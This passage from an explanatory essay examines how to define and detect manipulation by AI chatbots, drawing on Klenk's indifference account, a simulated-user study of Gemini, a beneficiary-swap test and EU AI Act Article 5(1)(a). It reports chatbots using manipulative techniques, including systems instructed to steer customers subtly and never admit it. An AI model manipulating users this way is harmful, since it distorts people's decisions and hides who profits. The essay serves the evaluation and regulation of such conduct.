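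Klenk's solution is to define manipulation by indifference instead of intention. On this definition, an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons to the person doesn't explain its form. The false warning counts as manipulative because its effect on sales fully explains it. The definition also works for systems without intentions, because an evaluator can ask what function a message serves. Klenk (2025) similarly argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that technology in general can matter morally because of how it shapes people's responses, whether or not one thinks it has a mind.

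Klenk acknowledges that defining manipulation in terms of indifference might make every chatbot manipulative, including the helpful ones, because a language model that only predicts text isn't trying to reveal reasons to anyone. To narrow the definition, Klenk suggests that the evaluator work out what the system would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and compare that with what it did produce.

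Akbulut and colleagues ran a version of this comparison with simulated users. Gemini used a manipulative technique in 1.9% of its replies when instructed to help the user reach a decision, 22.3% when given a side to argue for, and 64.5% when instructed to manipulate. Just giving it a side made manipulative replies about 12 times as common, though most people who write a chatbot's instructions would probably see a big difference between "argue for this" and "manipulate". Checking only for an intention to manipulate would have cleared whoever told Gemini to argue for a side. The rates were much higher than in conversations with real people, so simulated users are better for comparing instructions than for estimating what customers will see.

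A simpler form of the same check is to change who profits from the advice. If the user's reasons determined the advice, it would stay the same. The evaluator doesn't have to judge anyone's state of mind, and the check works on bias that came from training, as long as the evaluator can change the beneficiary. But it doesn't detect pressure applied equally to every product, such as false urgency about whatever the customer is looking at. It can also flag legitimate advice, such as when a pharmacist recommends whichever of two identical medicines the shop stocks and so changes the recommendation when the supplier changes.

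### Three hard cases

The tests give the same answer for a chatbot that secretly pushes a bad pension, but different answers for the three cases below. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

| Case | Hidden | Impairs reasoning | Harms the user | Users would object | Changes with the beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid medical alert that is correct | Who paid | No | No | Some might | No, if guidelines decide |
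| Labelled promotion that still works | The method | Probably | Not shown | A few | Yes |
| Healthy food at eye level | Mostly | Arguably | No | Probably few | Yes, if a sponsor can buy the shelf |

Suppose a vaccine maker pays for an alert reminding doctors about a vaccine their patients should have under national guidelines. The doctors can see the alert but don't know who paid for it. Without an alert, 40% of eligible patients get the vaccine. With one, 50% do, whether the vaccine maker paid for it or an independent committee wrote it. The paid alert raises vaccination by 10 percentage points, but none of that increase comes from the sponsor's interest, so the alert isn't steering in the sense that matters to patients. The payment may still be illegal, and doctors may reasonably want to know about it.

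Checking this one alert could miss a bias in the whole programme. If reminders exist only for treatments somebody will pay to promote, cheap treatments without a sponsor get forgotten. An evaluator should compare the full set of alerts with those a disinterested committee would choose.

The labelled promotion is closer to steering. In the book experiments, the chatbot kept most of its influence even when the promotion was labelled. There is little to object to under the harm test, since the sponsored books were about as good as their rivals. But the promotion fails the swap test, because sponsorship alone determined which book got the warm description. The label disclosed the sponsorship but left the descriptions slanted. An ad in a separate box is easier to defend, however many people click on it, if the answer next to it would be the same without the ad.

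Public-health nudges try to improve people's choices by changing how options appear. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people think. They call placing healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria "plausibly manipulative", because it works outside awareness and exploits a bias. They add that the benefit may justify it.

Defenders of nudges reply that some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that this doesn't make all deliberate influence acceptable. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't permit a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out the door.

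If a snack company paid to put crisps at eye level on the same shelf, the mechanism would be identical and equally hidden. Anyone who accepts the fruit but objects to the crisps must therefore be judging by harm, or by what customers would endorse, and not by whether the influence is hidden. This is a reason to report the size of a drift separately from any judgment about it. Two evaluators who disagree about whether the cafeteria's new layout is acceptable can still agree that it changed 8% of lunches.

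### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act combines several of these tests. It bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that meets all of the following conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
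- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to that person, to someone else or to a group.

Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the ban applies only if all of the conditions are met. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the article means.

The ban on manipulation has been in force since February 2025, along with seven others, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. In 2026 the EU revised the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed some of the Act's other requirements. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the changes keep the law's main provisions. Two more bans took effect on December 2, 2026, covering AI systems that make sexual images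 of real people without their consent and those that make child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for violating them at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the ban on manipulation.

An evaluator would start with the technique, and the best evidence of it is the instructions given to the AI system. The chatbots in the fund experiment had instructions to steer people subtly and never admit it, which would be hard to explain away. Without such instructions, the evaluator has to rely on coding the replies, which is problematic in borderline cases. The technique doesn't have to be hidden, because the Act's preamble also covers people who are aware of a technique but can still be deceived by it or can't resist it. That would include Klenk's exhausting subscription page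 if an AI system ran it.

The article covers distorting effects that nobody intended, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. Under the preamble, nobody needs to have intended significant harm either. The Commission's guidelines go further and include systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, which is close to Klenk's position.

A randomized trial is well suited to showing that a system changed people's decisions, because the comparison group shows what they would have decided without it. The trial can't show by itself that the system impaired their ability to decide, since good information changes decisions too. To check for impairment, an evaluator can test what people understand afterwards. If chatbot users are worse than the comparison group at saying which fund costs less, the chatbot has damaged the knowledge they needed.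 If they understand the fees better and still choose differently, the chatbot has probably persuaded them.

Significant harm is the hardest part to prove. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't ethically cause real harm in an experiment, which is why their study counted smaller effects. An evaluator would have to measure the drift with low stakes and then work out how much harm it does in actual use. The factors in the Commission's guidelines include how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone.

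None of the three hard cases looks likely to break the ban. The correct alert and the healthy shelf do no significant harm, and the shelf isn't an AI system. Under the preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The guidelines give an example similar to the nudge, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. They conclude that the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, even if quitting is unpleasant.

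Practice Fusion's pain alert would be more likely to meet the article's harm requirement, because the article covers harm to people other than the decision-maker, and doctors were prescribing dangerous drugs to patients. But the article probably wouldn't apply, because the alert followed fixed rules that people had written, and the Act's preamble excludes such software from its definition of AI.

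The ban in Article 5(1)(a) may also miss the most profitable kind of drift. Suppose a chatbot moves 5% of a million customers to an insurance plan that costs £20 a year more and covers nothing extra. Together they lose £1 million a year, but no customer loses much. The article mentions harm to a group, so one could argue that the total loss counts. But if a court considered each customer's loss separately, an evaluator could prove the drift and still have no case.
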